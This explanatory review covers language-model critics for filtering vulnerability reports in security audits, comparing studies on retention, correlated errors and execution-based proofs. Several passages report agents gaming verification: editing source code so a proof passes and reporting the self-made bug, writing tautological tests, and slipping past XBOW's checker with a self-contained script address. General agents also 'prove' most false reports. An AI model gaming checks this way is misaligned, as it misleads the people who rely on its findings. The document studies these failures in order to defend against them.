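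The best version of LLM4PFA missed about 13 of the 105 bugs, and the GPT-4o version missed about 26, though Du and colleagues describe the tool's recall as high. The precision figures also overstate how well it would do in practice. The team excluded alarms that reviewers couldn't resolve and those with missing code, and it estimates that more than 90% of the analyser's alarms are false in practice. If only one alarm in ten were real, the precision of LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would be about 62% instead of 83%. Du also led the development of LLM4PFA, so an independent test would be useful.

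Each alarm took a Tencent reviewer about ten minutes, and a second reviewer checks every alarm that the first calls false. The models took less than two minutes per alarm and cost at most 12 cents. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of the two human rounds. If it replaced the first, people would still review every alarm it dismissed and could catch the real bugs, but they would also have to read nearly all the false alarms once. To save more, the company would have to trust the model's dismissals and lose at least one real bug in ten.

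### Critics that removed less

Sun and colleagues, whose test with a web application scanner was described earlier, had less success. Their critic, GLM-4, judged all 91 findings one by one, removing 10 of the 21 false ones and keeping 48 of the 70 real ones. When the prompt told it where to look for evidence, it kept 54 real findings but removed no more false ones. Even with this prompt, the critic discarded 16 real findings and raised precision only from 77% to 83%.

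The critic removed ten false findings, all of them alleged SQL injections, but it also discarded 13 of the 18 real SQL injections. It saw the application's responses but not its source code, and a database error can appear in a response whether or not the flaw is real. It removed none of the nine false findings of other types.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions. The 48% reduction in false findings has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 76%, and the advantage of the tailored prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.26). On findings from a second scanner, ZAP, the critic kept 48 of 55 real ones and removed 8 of 27 false ones. It again removed real findings that it couldn't confirm from the response, this time seven command injections whose output wasn't visible.

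A more cautious rule can prevent most such losses. In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked models to score their agreement with each alert from 0 to 10, and dismissed only alerts that scored below 1. On a sample of 403 alerts from the OWASP Benchmark, some models identified about 62.5% of the false alarms without dismissing any of the 275 correct alerts. On 114 findings from a real project, the best model dismissed 22 of the 65 false alarms and none of the 49 correct findings.

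Wagner and colleagues tested many models and highlight those that lost no flaws, so these models might well lose some in a new sample. A critic that lost none of 49 flaws could still have a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The models are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest. But the approach is attractive because a team can choose the cutoff based on how serious a missed flaw would be.

These tests started with different shares of real alerts, from 24% at Tencent to 77% in Sun and colleagues' study, so their final precision figures aren't comparable. The next table applies each critic's measured rates to the same hypothetical batch of 100 candidates, 20 of them real.

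| Critic and test | Retention rate | False pass rate | Precision, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent | 96% | 5% | 84% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java, the same critic | 74% | 36% | 34% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java, GPT-5 with OpenHands | 33% | 7% | 56% |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java, DeepSeek with OpenHands | 100% | 61% | 29% |
| Du and colleagues, basic prompt with Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 74% | 22% |
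| Du and colleagues, LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 88% | 6% | 79% |
| Sun and colleagues, tailored prompt with GLM-4 | 77% | 52% | 27% |
| Wagner and colleagues, real project, best model | 100% | 66% | 27% |

Only two of these critics kept more than 85% of the real findings while removing most of the false ones. Both could work through the code in stages and judged fairly narrow claims, such as whether a variable is used or a pointer can be null. Two others kept every real finding but left more than 60% of the false alarms for people to read.

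### Candidates written by language models

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested critics on candidates that came from language models, which is much closer to a two-model audit. They used DeepSec, an open source harness, to scan about 150 files of a production TypeScript system whose flaws weren't public at the time. Each model listed its candidates, then judged them in a separate session. They prompted the critic to review the source code adversarially and didn't allow it to run anything.

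Galea Curmi and Wilde checked the reports that the critic had rejected for 12 of the models, with two runs each. They had other models review the source code, and they ran proofs of concept. The critic had wrongly rejected 680 of the 1,232 reports (55%). Another 541 were false, and 11 remained uncertain.

The audit lost fewer flaws than that suggests, because a critic often rejected one report of a flaw but kept another report of the same flaw. With duplicates merged within each run, the critics kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, a retention rate of about 90%. Rates for individual models ranged from 77.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 98.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

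| Model, as its own critic | Reports not kept, both runs | Of these, true | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 96.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 66 | 77.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 have high retention rates mainly because they rejected very few reports, and every report that Grok rejected was true. The published false-report rates allow a rough estimate of how many bad findings the critics kept. Over its two runs, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 3 false reports and kept about 26 findings that were false or that nobody could confirm, so it removed only about a tenth of such findings. DeepSeek V4 Flash removed around 60% of them but lost a fifth of the real findings. Filtering multiplied the odds that a finding was real by about 1.1 for GPT-5.6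 Sol, about 2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 21 for Xiong and Zhang's agent on C and C++ alerts.

Part of the difference is that roughly nine in ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's candidates were real before any review, which left its critic few false ones to remove. DeepSec already instructs the generator to look for safeguards and leave out anything those safeguards fully block, so the generator does much of the critic's usual work before it reports a candidate. The same models might be more useful as critics of a generator that reported more false vulnerabilities.

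The retention rates may also be slightly unfair to the critics. For most models, a large share of the confirmed findings were ordinary bugs, but the critic's prompt asked whether each finding was both real and exploitable. A critic that rejected a harmless bug was following its instructions, yet the later count would have treated the rejection as the loss of a true finding. Because every model judged only its own candidates, a low rate could also reflect unusually difficult candidates as well as a poor critic.

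Even so, this is the most relevant test of the critic alone. It covers only one codebase, but it uses recent models, and its results are much weaker than the best results on analyser alerts. The critics had a retention rate of 90% and rejected more true reports than false ones, so the second reading brought little benefit for the effort.

### Critics trained for the job

The critics so far were general models working from instructions. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge code, though this hasn't always helped. Du and colleagues tested four older detectors, all trained on collections of known flaws, on the Tencent alarms. One of them, LineVul, whose training data was mostly sound code, called every alarm false. This gave it an accuracy of 76%, but it missed all 105 real bugs.

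#### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known early example of a language model trained as a critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it from the GPT-4 family to help people assess code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It reads a programming question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them. In a two-model audit, it would be closer to the generator than the critic, because it looks for bugs itself instead of judging bugs that have already been proposed.

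To train CriticGPT on code with known bugs, its developers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The developers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Versions trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for.

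CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs more often than they did. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because they made more claims.

They added a search procedure to control this tradeoff. The system makes CriticGPT continue its critique with another quoted passage, tries several continuations, keeps the best and repeats, which produces 28 possible critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

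reward model score + (length modifier × number of quoted passages)

A higher length modifier favours critiques that raise more problems, so they catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. OpenAI describes this as a way to configure the balance between precision and recall. This is useful for an audit because a team can change the balance without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help human reviewers most.

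OpenAI's summary and the paper's abstract differ on what one of the headline results compares. According to the summary, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The abstract gives the same figure for a comparison between model-written and human critiques. We couldn't derive a retention rate from either version, because people can prefer a critique that contains a false claim.

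CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and couldn't open other files. Inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and McAleese and colleagues say the critic still reported nonexistent bugs at a high rate. The study is better evidence that training can improve a critic than of how well a critic would do on a large repository.

#### A reviewer tuned for precision

By late 2025, OpenAI had trained a successor to CriticGPT that could search a whole repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it, as part of its Codex models, to review proposed changes to software. Like CriticGPT, the newer model looks for bugs of any kind and writes its own comments.

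Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to get fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to ignore a noisy reviewer. They want a comment only if its expected value is positive:

(chance it is right × cost the bug would have caused) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Cloudflare tunes its hunters the opposite way. Both choices make sense because the Codex reviewer's comments go straight to a developer, while a hunter's candidates go to a critic first.

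OpenAI uses separate checkers to score a model's code during training and to review code for people. The training checkers can be over-sensitive because nobody has to read their false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that one checker used for both jobs could fail at both. Cloudflare may run a similar risk by using its critic's rejections to guide later searches for vulnerabilities.

In their human evaluation, a GPT-5 model that saw only the proposed change found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Letting it access the repository and run code improved both precision and recall, and special training improved the results further. This comparison, which used a newer model and ordinary software changes, agrees with Xiong and Zhang's finding that a critic needs to move around the code.

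The same underlying model writes Codex's code and serves as the reviewer. Developers changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the model can still review its own work. That is weak evidence, because a developer may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one, and the figures don't include bugs that the reviewer missed. When the team gave the reviewer less compute, its recall of known bugs fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. A critic given little compute may therefore look adequate when tested on human code but miss more of the bugs in a related model's code.

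#### Training against a map of the code

*Graph Is the Verifier* trains an agent, VulAgentRL, specifically to judge vulnerabilities. The agent investigates a function by querying a code property graph, which records the program's structure and how data moves through it. In training, the agent first imitates a teacher's investigations. It then conducts its own, starting with short functions and moving on to longer ones, and receives a reward for each report.

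VulAgentRL calculates the agent's reward with fixed rules. A report that the software can't read scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the verdict and the type of flaw are correct and whether the evidence matches the graph, so the agent can't raise its score by inventing a function call. The rules take little compute and always give the same report the same score. CriticGPT instead learned from a reward model, which can be wrong about which critiques are good.

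The graph shows whether one function calls another, but not whether the agent has drawn the right conclusion from the call. The reward for the conclusion depends on reference answers derived from the teacher, so if the teacher wrongly labels some kind of flaw harmless, the agent will be rewarded for doing the same.

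## Repeated runs and pairs made from different models

A language model that audits the same code twice with the same instructions will often report different vulnerabilities. Cloudflare reports that a single run of its original audit skill found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. This fraction is rough because Cloudflare doesn't say how many runs it compared. It also says that re-runs of its full harness keep finding new bugs.

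Snyk (2026) measured the variation in a larger test. It ran each of five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications (250 runs) and compared the results with 44 findings from its own static analyser, Snyk Code. Snyk sells this analyser, which competes with language models, and acknowledges that the test measures agreement with Snyk Code, not accuracy. In the table, matched findings are among those 44, while unmatched findings may be false or may be real vulnerabilities that Snyk Code missed.

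| Model and effort setting | Unmatched findings | Unmatched, seen in one run only | Unmatched, seen in all five | Matched, seen in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 1 | 3 | 25 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 36 | 17 | 6 | 26 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 37 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 25 | 5 | 29 of 36 |
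| All five | 161 | 80 | 22 | 134 of 158 |

Half of the unmatched findings appeared in only one of five identical runs, while 85% of the matched ones appeared in all five. The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. Snyk counted a match whenever a model named the right type of flaw, but it treated two unmatched findings as the same only if the file and line agreed as well. If a model reported the same unmatched flaw on a slightly different line in each run, Snyk would have counted five findings that each appeared once.

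Repetition doesn't prove that a finding is real, either. Two unmatched findings, both alleged SQL injections, each turned up in all 25 model runs on its application. Snyk thinks one is a real flaw that its analyser missed. The other is false, because the function that supposedly queries a database only prints the text and returns an empty list. If the models named the same line every time, these two account for 10 of the table's 22 findings that appeared in all five runs.

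### What pooling adds

A finding that appears in only one run may still be correct. If a model has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle flaw in any one run, it has a 67% chance of finding it at least once in five independent runs. In about three-fifths of the cases where it finds the flaw, it does so only once. In Hu and colleagues' GPTLens test, the auditor named the known flaw in CVE-2018-13836 in just one of three trials when allowed three answers.

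One test supports pooling, which means collecting the candidates from every run before the critic judges them. In the test, summarised by the security training company PentesterLab (2026), the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. PentesterLab advises that the best model may be one a team can afford to run repeatedly, as long as the team also checks the results properly.

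Pooling added much less in Snyk's test. Adding up one average run from each configuration gives 71 unmatched findings and between 139 and 153 matched ones. Pooling all five runs gives 161 unmatched findings, more than double, and 158 matched ones, an increase of at most 14%. If every unmatched finding were false, a critic with a false pass rate of 20% would let through about 32 of them with pooling, instead of 14.

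Differences in the code and the listed flaws help explain the gap between this result and Cloudflare's. Snyk's applications are small enough for a model to read whole, and its list contains the kinds of flaw that a conventional analyser recognises. In a large repository, each run covers a small part of the code, so more flaws remain for another run to find. But extra runs don't help with flaws that the model always misses. On the largest of Snyk's applications, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort gave very consistent results, and in all five runs it missed every path traversal flaw on the list (these flaws let an outsider reach files that should be off limits).

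A team could also use repetition as a filter. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all five of Snyk's runs would have retained 85% of the matched findings and 14% of the unmatched ones. Those rates are better than those of most critics in the previous section, although they are calculated using Snyk's list as ground truth. But this filter discards the flaws a model finds only occasionally, which are the reason for running it several times.

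Pooled runs also produce duplicate reports, which can be a problem when the critic's verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose five runs report the same false flaw and the critic judges each copy separately, with an independent 20% chance of accepting it. The chance that it accepts at least one copy is 67%. The extra chances also make real flaws more likely to be accepted, as they did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. In practice, critics repeat many of their verdicts, so both effects would be smaller.

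### Varying the search

Changing how agents search can uncover flaws that a re-run wouldn't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two searches of 15 open source projects with the same model, Mythos Preview. In one, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. In the other, agents worked independently in places Anthropic assigned. The first group found 266 vulnerabilities and the second found 21, with 12 in common. The first group used about four times as much text, and a separate arbiter agent decided which of its findings were valid.

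The overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws both searches missed. The independent agents looked only in each project's core code, where the first group made about half its finds, or around 133. The first group found 12 of the 21 flaws (57%) that the independent agents found. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core code, there were about 230, and the two searches together found around 140 of them. The true total is probably higher, because two searches are more likely to overlap on easy flaws than on hard ones.

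Pooling different models may widen the search further. In *Beyond Fable*, Karsten Nohl of the security group Allurity had four models review two web applications and sorted their findings into 53 categories of vulnerability. Only two categories appeared in all four models' findings. The overlap may be understated, because one model reviewed only one of the applications and the counts include unconfirmed findings. The models also received different instructions, which could explain much of the difference between them. When Nohl split Claude's single prompt into several steps, its findings on one application rose from 22 to 43.

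There is also some evidence against mixing models. *Refute-or-Promote* cites an earlier result in which repeated samples from one model beat a mixture of models by 6.6%. Adding a weaker generator may produce more false candidates than new flaws.

### A critic whose scores change

Critics also vary between runs, and GPTLens's critic did so even at temperature 0. In a note dated 26 October 2023 in the system's public code repository, git-disl's *GPTLens*, the developers reported that the critic's output for the same input had changed between dates. They suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4. They added worked examples to the critic's prompt to make its scores more consistent, but gave no figures on whether this helped.

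The auditor had also drifted. On 16 September, GPT-4 easily found the misnamed constructor in CVE-2018-19830, the flaw that received three scores of nine in the published example, but by 28 September the model had difficulty finding it.

Changes like these can make a fixed cutoff unreliable. For example, git-disl suggests treating a combined score below 5 as no vulnerability. If an update lowered every score by a point, some real flaws would fall below that cutoff even though nobody had changed the harness. These are brief notes about a model from 2023, but the cause they suggest remains. Cloudflare warns that suppliers can change a model's temperature, caching or reasoning allowance within a single version. A retention rate measured one month may therefore be out of date the next.

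### How shared mistakes weaken a filter

Random variation changes which leads a model follows in a given run, but not what it learned in training. Anthropic calls agents built on the same model "low variance" and warns that when one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. In Snyk's test, three different Claude models reported the same false SQL injection in every run, and a critic with the same misconception would have confirmed it.

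The earlier example had 100 candidates, 20 of them real, and a critic with a retention rate of 95% and a false pass rate of 20%. Suppose that half of the 80 false candidates come from misconceptions the critic shares, and that it accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The table also shows what happens when a second critic with the same rates reviews the candidates the first one kept.

| | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
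|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, no shared misconceptions | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| One critic, half the false candidates shared | 19 | 44 | 30% |
| Two critics, no shared misconceptions | 18 | 3 | 85% |
| Two critics, half the false candidates shared | 18 | 34 | 35% |

The second critic raises precision by about 30 percentage points in one case but only about 5 in the other. Running the same critic again mainly removes its random errors.

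Unanimous rejection can also be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that its reviewers all rejected a flaw in the lcms2 colour-management library. The flaw later went back into review and was assigned CVE-2026-41254.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using another model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models from different developers are more alike than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

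| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. These increases are small compared with the agreement between models in general, so using models from different companies would remove only some of the shared errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. If that still holds, two leading models of 2026 may have more errors in common than two less accurate ones.

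*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a more hopeful figure. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, a larger model, Llama3.1-70B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This doesn't contradict the 60%, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen was consistently wrong, including those that Llama answered correctly. The 9.6% figure is more relevant to a critic because it measures how many of the generator's errors the critic would repeat. But it comes from one pair of older models of very different sizes.

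Voting among many models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

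### Whether models favour their own answers

A model might also accept its own mistakes more readily than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was in general and how believable each model's errors were.

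As judges, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. Hiding the author's identity and starting a new session, two common precautions in audit harnesses, didn't remove the bias.

Jin and colleagues also asked models to answer again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. This suggests that the models erred mainly because they misread the image, and less because their earlier answer swayed them. If the generator and critic are the same model, withholding the generator's reasoning from the critic, as Yan recommends, may likewise have limited value, because the critic may make the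 same mistake without seeing that reasoning.

Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results with a narrower question. The model checked one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, and based its verdict on the result. This withdrew 24% of the wrong acceptances but also 12% of the correct ones. A team with only one model could try something similar with code, though the gain was modest and came from images.

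In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of same-model and mixed pairs. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and calculated how much each verifier would raise precision. Verifiers helped most with answers from another model family, less with answers from their own family, and least with their own answers. They accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

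Lu and colleagues found that the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work, likely in part because they had already checked it while answering. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their answers and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This may also be why GPT-5.6 Sol rejected so few of its own reports in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test.

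### The choice for an audit

Cloudflare uses a different model for its second round of judgment, while GPTLens and Anthropic's published setup use the same model as generator and critic. The research above supports Cloudflare's choice, but little of it concerns code, and using a different model doesn't guarantee a better critic.

A critic from another family may fail to recognize a real flaw that the generator found. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were incorrect. An auditing critic examines the code instead of comparing answers, but it can also reject a real flaw that it isn't capable of recognizing. A critic that is the same model as the generator at least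 has the knowledge that produced the finding, so a critic from another family makes most sense when it is about as capable as the generator.

No published study of vulnerability finding seems to have compared same-model and mixed pairs on the same candidates with everything else held constant. The nearest ones change something else as well:

- *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) combines models in the cloud with a separate local model that checks their findings. The checker improved precision, though many false alarms on sound code remained. The paper treats the improvement as confirmation that mixed designs are better, but it shows only that adding a checker helped. A checker of the same model might have done as well.
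- Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, tried 25 configurations across five model families. One model writes a security rule and another judges whether the code obeys it. The model that writes the rule sees both the vulnerable code and its repair, which an auditor looking for unknown flaws never has.
- *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI look for planted defects. Each missed different ones, and together they found them all. The defects were in written instructions for AI agents, though, and the test measured how many defects the models found, not how well they rejected false ones.

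The most relevant field evidence comes from *Refute-or-Promote*, which added a critic from another model family after several rounds of same-family review. Over a month of searching real software, that critic rejected about five candidates that the earlier rounds had passed, roughly 3% of all rejections. It also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved for one project. Stopping five false reports before they reach a maintainer is worthwhile, but the critic also received much less background than some of the earlier reviewers. A fresh reviewer from the same family, given equally little background, might have caught some of them.

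## Checks that run the code

Running the application would have exposed the false SQL injection that three Claude models mistook for a real one in Snyk's test. Such a check can use ordinary software to observe what the program does, instead of relying on a model to infer it from source code.

### Crashes, failing tests and replayed requests

A memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer adds checks to a program when developers build it. If the program then reads past the end of a block of memory, or uses memory that it has already released, the detector stops it and reports the error. It catches an error only if a test triggers it, so a run without errors is weak evidence that the program has none. It also can't detect a missing password check or any other flaw that doesn't cause a memory error.

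A reproducible failing test can cover more kinds of flaw. It runs the program and fails if the outcome differs from what should have happened. The evidence is stronger if the test passes once a patch has removed the suspected cause, and Cloudflare requires this change from fail to pass before its automatic patches can go forward. But a person or a model still has to decide what should have happened, and if they get that wrong, the test can fail convincingly even when the code is correct.

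When the target is a running web service, an agent can give ordinary code the request that it believes triggers the flaw, and the code can resend the request and measure the response. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt's talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, explains how the security company XBOW does this. For an alleged SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests that should delay the reply by different amounts, and XBOW's code times both. In other cases, the testers plant a random string, called a canary, where no outsider should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly got past a security barrier, because the string would be very hard to guess.

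### The 112 Firefox reports

In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced while searching Firefox. Carlini and colleagues state that every one was a true positive. They say this is because memory errors are particularly easy to verify, since tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations".

All 112 were real bugs, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 of them as security-sensitive. Precision was therefore 100% for bugs and 20% for vulnerabilities, a gap much like the one in curl's review of its scanner findings. Anthropic says a Mozilla researcher had encouraged it to submit everything in bulk, including crashes that might have no bearing on security, so the 20% doesn't mean that a filter failed.

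Mozilla then built its own harness. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier audits, in which GPT-4 or Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Agents that write and run test cases "completely changed this". The models had also improved a great deal by then, and Mozilla did not test the two changes separately.

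Even with AddressSanitizer, there were some false positives. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security, in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, that the harness had produced fewer than 15. It also found at least 271 real bugs, so at most about 5% of its findings were false positives. Most arose because an agent had changed some precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing. In those cases the program may well have misbehaved as reported, but not in a way that could affect an ordinary user, and AddressSanitizer can't distinguish such failures from ones that could.

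### Strict evidence and missed flaws

Stricter evidence requirements remove more false positives but also reject more real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets an outsider read any file on a server. A lenient checker accepts a single request that returns one well-known file, but this lets through more false positives. A strict checker requires a script that can fetch any file the checker chooses. This is harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may be unable to write one.

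When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn reported Firefox bugs into working attacks, it succeeded in only two cases after several hundred attempts. Requiring a working attack would therefore have discarded at least 20 of the 22 vulnerabilities. Fewer real vulnerabilities should be lost this way as models improve, since Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment on bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

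Mozilla generally doesn't ask for a working attack. It treats certain memory errors as serious as soon as AddressSanitizer reports them, and assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. This policy lowers the risk of dismissing a real vulnerability and leaves engineers more time for repairs. It makes sense for a browser, whose developers want to fix memory errors anyway, but a small project with three hours a week for security might reasonably ask for more evidence.

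### Proofs that mislead

Letting an agent run commands doesn't ensure that it reads the results correctly. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent tried to confirm a flaw by reading a server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command made it read the one on its own machine instead.

Agents also found gaps in XBOW's automatic checkers. One checker opened a web address in a browser and looked for signs that an attacker's script had run on the site. It didn't check the type of address, so an agent could submit one that contained the script itself and pass without involving the site. Canaries are more robust, but finding one doesn't always show a vulnerability, because some programs expose data on purpose. Some home storage applications, for example, let their users read every file on the server.

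Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source code so that their proof works, then report the bug they just created. Other agents write tests that prove something true by definition, for example that a function for executing commands executes commands. Some proofs run correctly but depend on a threat model that makes no sense.

In response, Cloudflare requires each proof to run as a test against the unmodified code, and treats a finding without a working proof as fake. To catch findings that assume an implausible attacker, it makes each hunter state a threat model first, which the critic then tries to disprove.

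The rule about untouched code would exclude some legitimate Firefox reports. Firefox displays web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. When Mozilla's agents look for ways out of the sandbox, they may patch Firefox's source, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. The patch simulates an attacker who already controls that process. The same edit would be cheating in Cloudflare's harness, but it is a fair test under this threat model.

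A proof can also show that code is faulty without showing that an outsider's input can reach the fault in the full program. In Cloudflare's example of good evidence, a hunter compiled a thirty-line parsing loop and showed that it read from the wrong part of memory. Cloudflare checks in other stages whether an outsider's input can reach the loop.

### How often agents "prove" false reports

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 192 bug reports from seven large projects, including Chromium and OpenSSL. Half the reports were true and half false, and they covered ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Each agent had to produce a working proof of concept or declare the task impossible. The team then checked every proof of concept by hand.

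AnyPoC, which was compared with two general coding agents, divides the job of proving that a reported bug is real among several agents. An analyser first reads the code and documentation and rejects reports that contain factual errors. A second agent then writes and runs a proof. A checker, which can't see the second agent's reasoning, decides what signal would demonstrate the bug. It then runs the proof again in a fresh workspace and looks for that signal. It also rejects proofs that depend on an unrealistic set-up.

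In the table, a report counts as kept if the agent delivers any proof for it, valid or not. The last column applies each agent's rates to a batch in which 20% of the reports are true.

| Agent and model | True reports kept (of 96) | False reports kept (of 96) | Precision, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 94 | 92 | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 87 | 82 | 21% |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | 68 | 14 | 55% |
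| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 63 | 4 | 80% |

The general agents could run any code, but they were almost useless as critics because they produced supposed proofs for 96% and 85% of the false reports. About half of their proofs for true reports were also invalid. Some of these ran a separate script that imitated the program instead of the program itself, and others failed with an unrelated error.

AnyPoC did far better on false reports but rejected 28 or 33 of the 96 true ones, depending on the model. The comparison also favours AnyPoC, because Zhao and colleagues drew half the false reports from ones it had already rejected. The rest of the test used reports that other people had filed in the projects' bug trackers. AnyPoC still rejected most of the false reports there, keeping 8 of 48 with Opus and 1 of 48 with GPT-5.2-Codex. But it kept only 29 (60%) and 27 (56%) of the 48 true reports. Many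 of the critics that only read code lost fewer true findings, though they were tested on different candidates.

### OpenAnt: review before testing

Building a test for every candidate takes substantial resources, so a harness can have a critic review the candidates first. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open source system, released in June, that does this. Ordinary code finds the functions that outside input can reach, and models select the exposed ones and flag possible vulnerabilities. The critic then reasons as a remote attacker who has only a browser and no administrator rights. It must try several approaches before ruling out a flaw, and it may confirm one only if the flaw would harm someone other than the attacker.

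A model then writes a test and an isolated environment for each surviving candidate. If the test crashes or won't build, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. Korda and Evron ran the system on eight projects, with Claude Opus 4 as the critic.

| Step | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Flagged as possible vulnerabilities | 376 |
| Kept by the critic | 190 |
| Reproduced by a test | 144 |
| Test inconclusive | 24 |
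| Test ran but did not reproduce the flaw | 13 |
| Test failed with an error | 8 |
| Attack blocked | 1 |

The tests reproduced 144 of the findings the critic kept, or 75.8%. Korda and Evron call this independent validation of the critic and a lower bound on its accuracy. It would be a lower bound if every reproduction were genuine, but the model writes each test, and the test's output determines whether the flaw counts as confirmed. OpenAnt has no separate checker like AnyPoC's, and Korda and Evron report no human review of the reproductions. Some could be wrong, since general agents readily "proved" false reports in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

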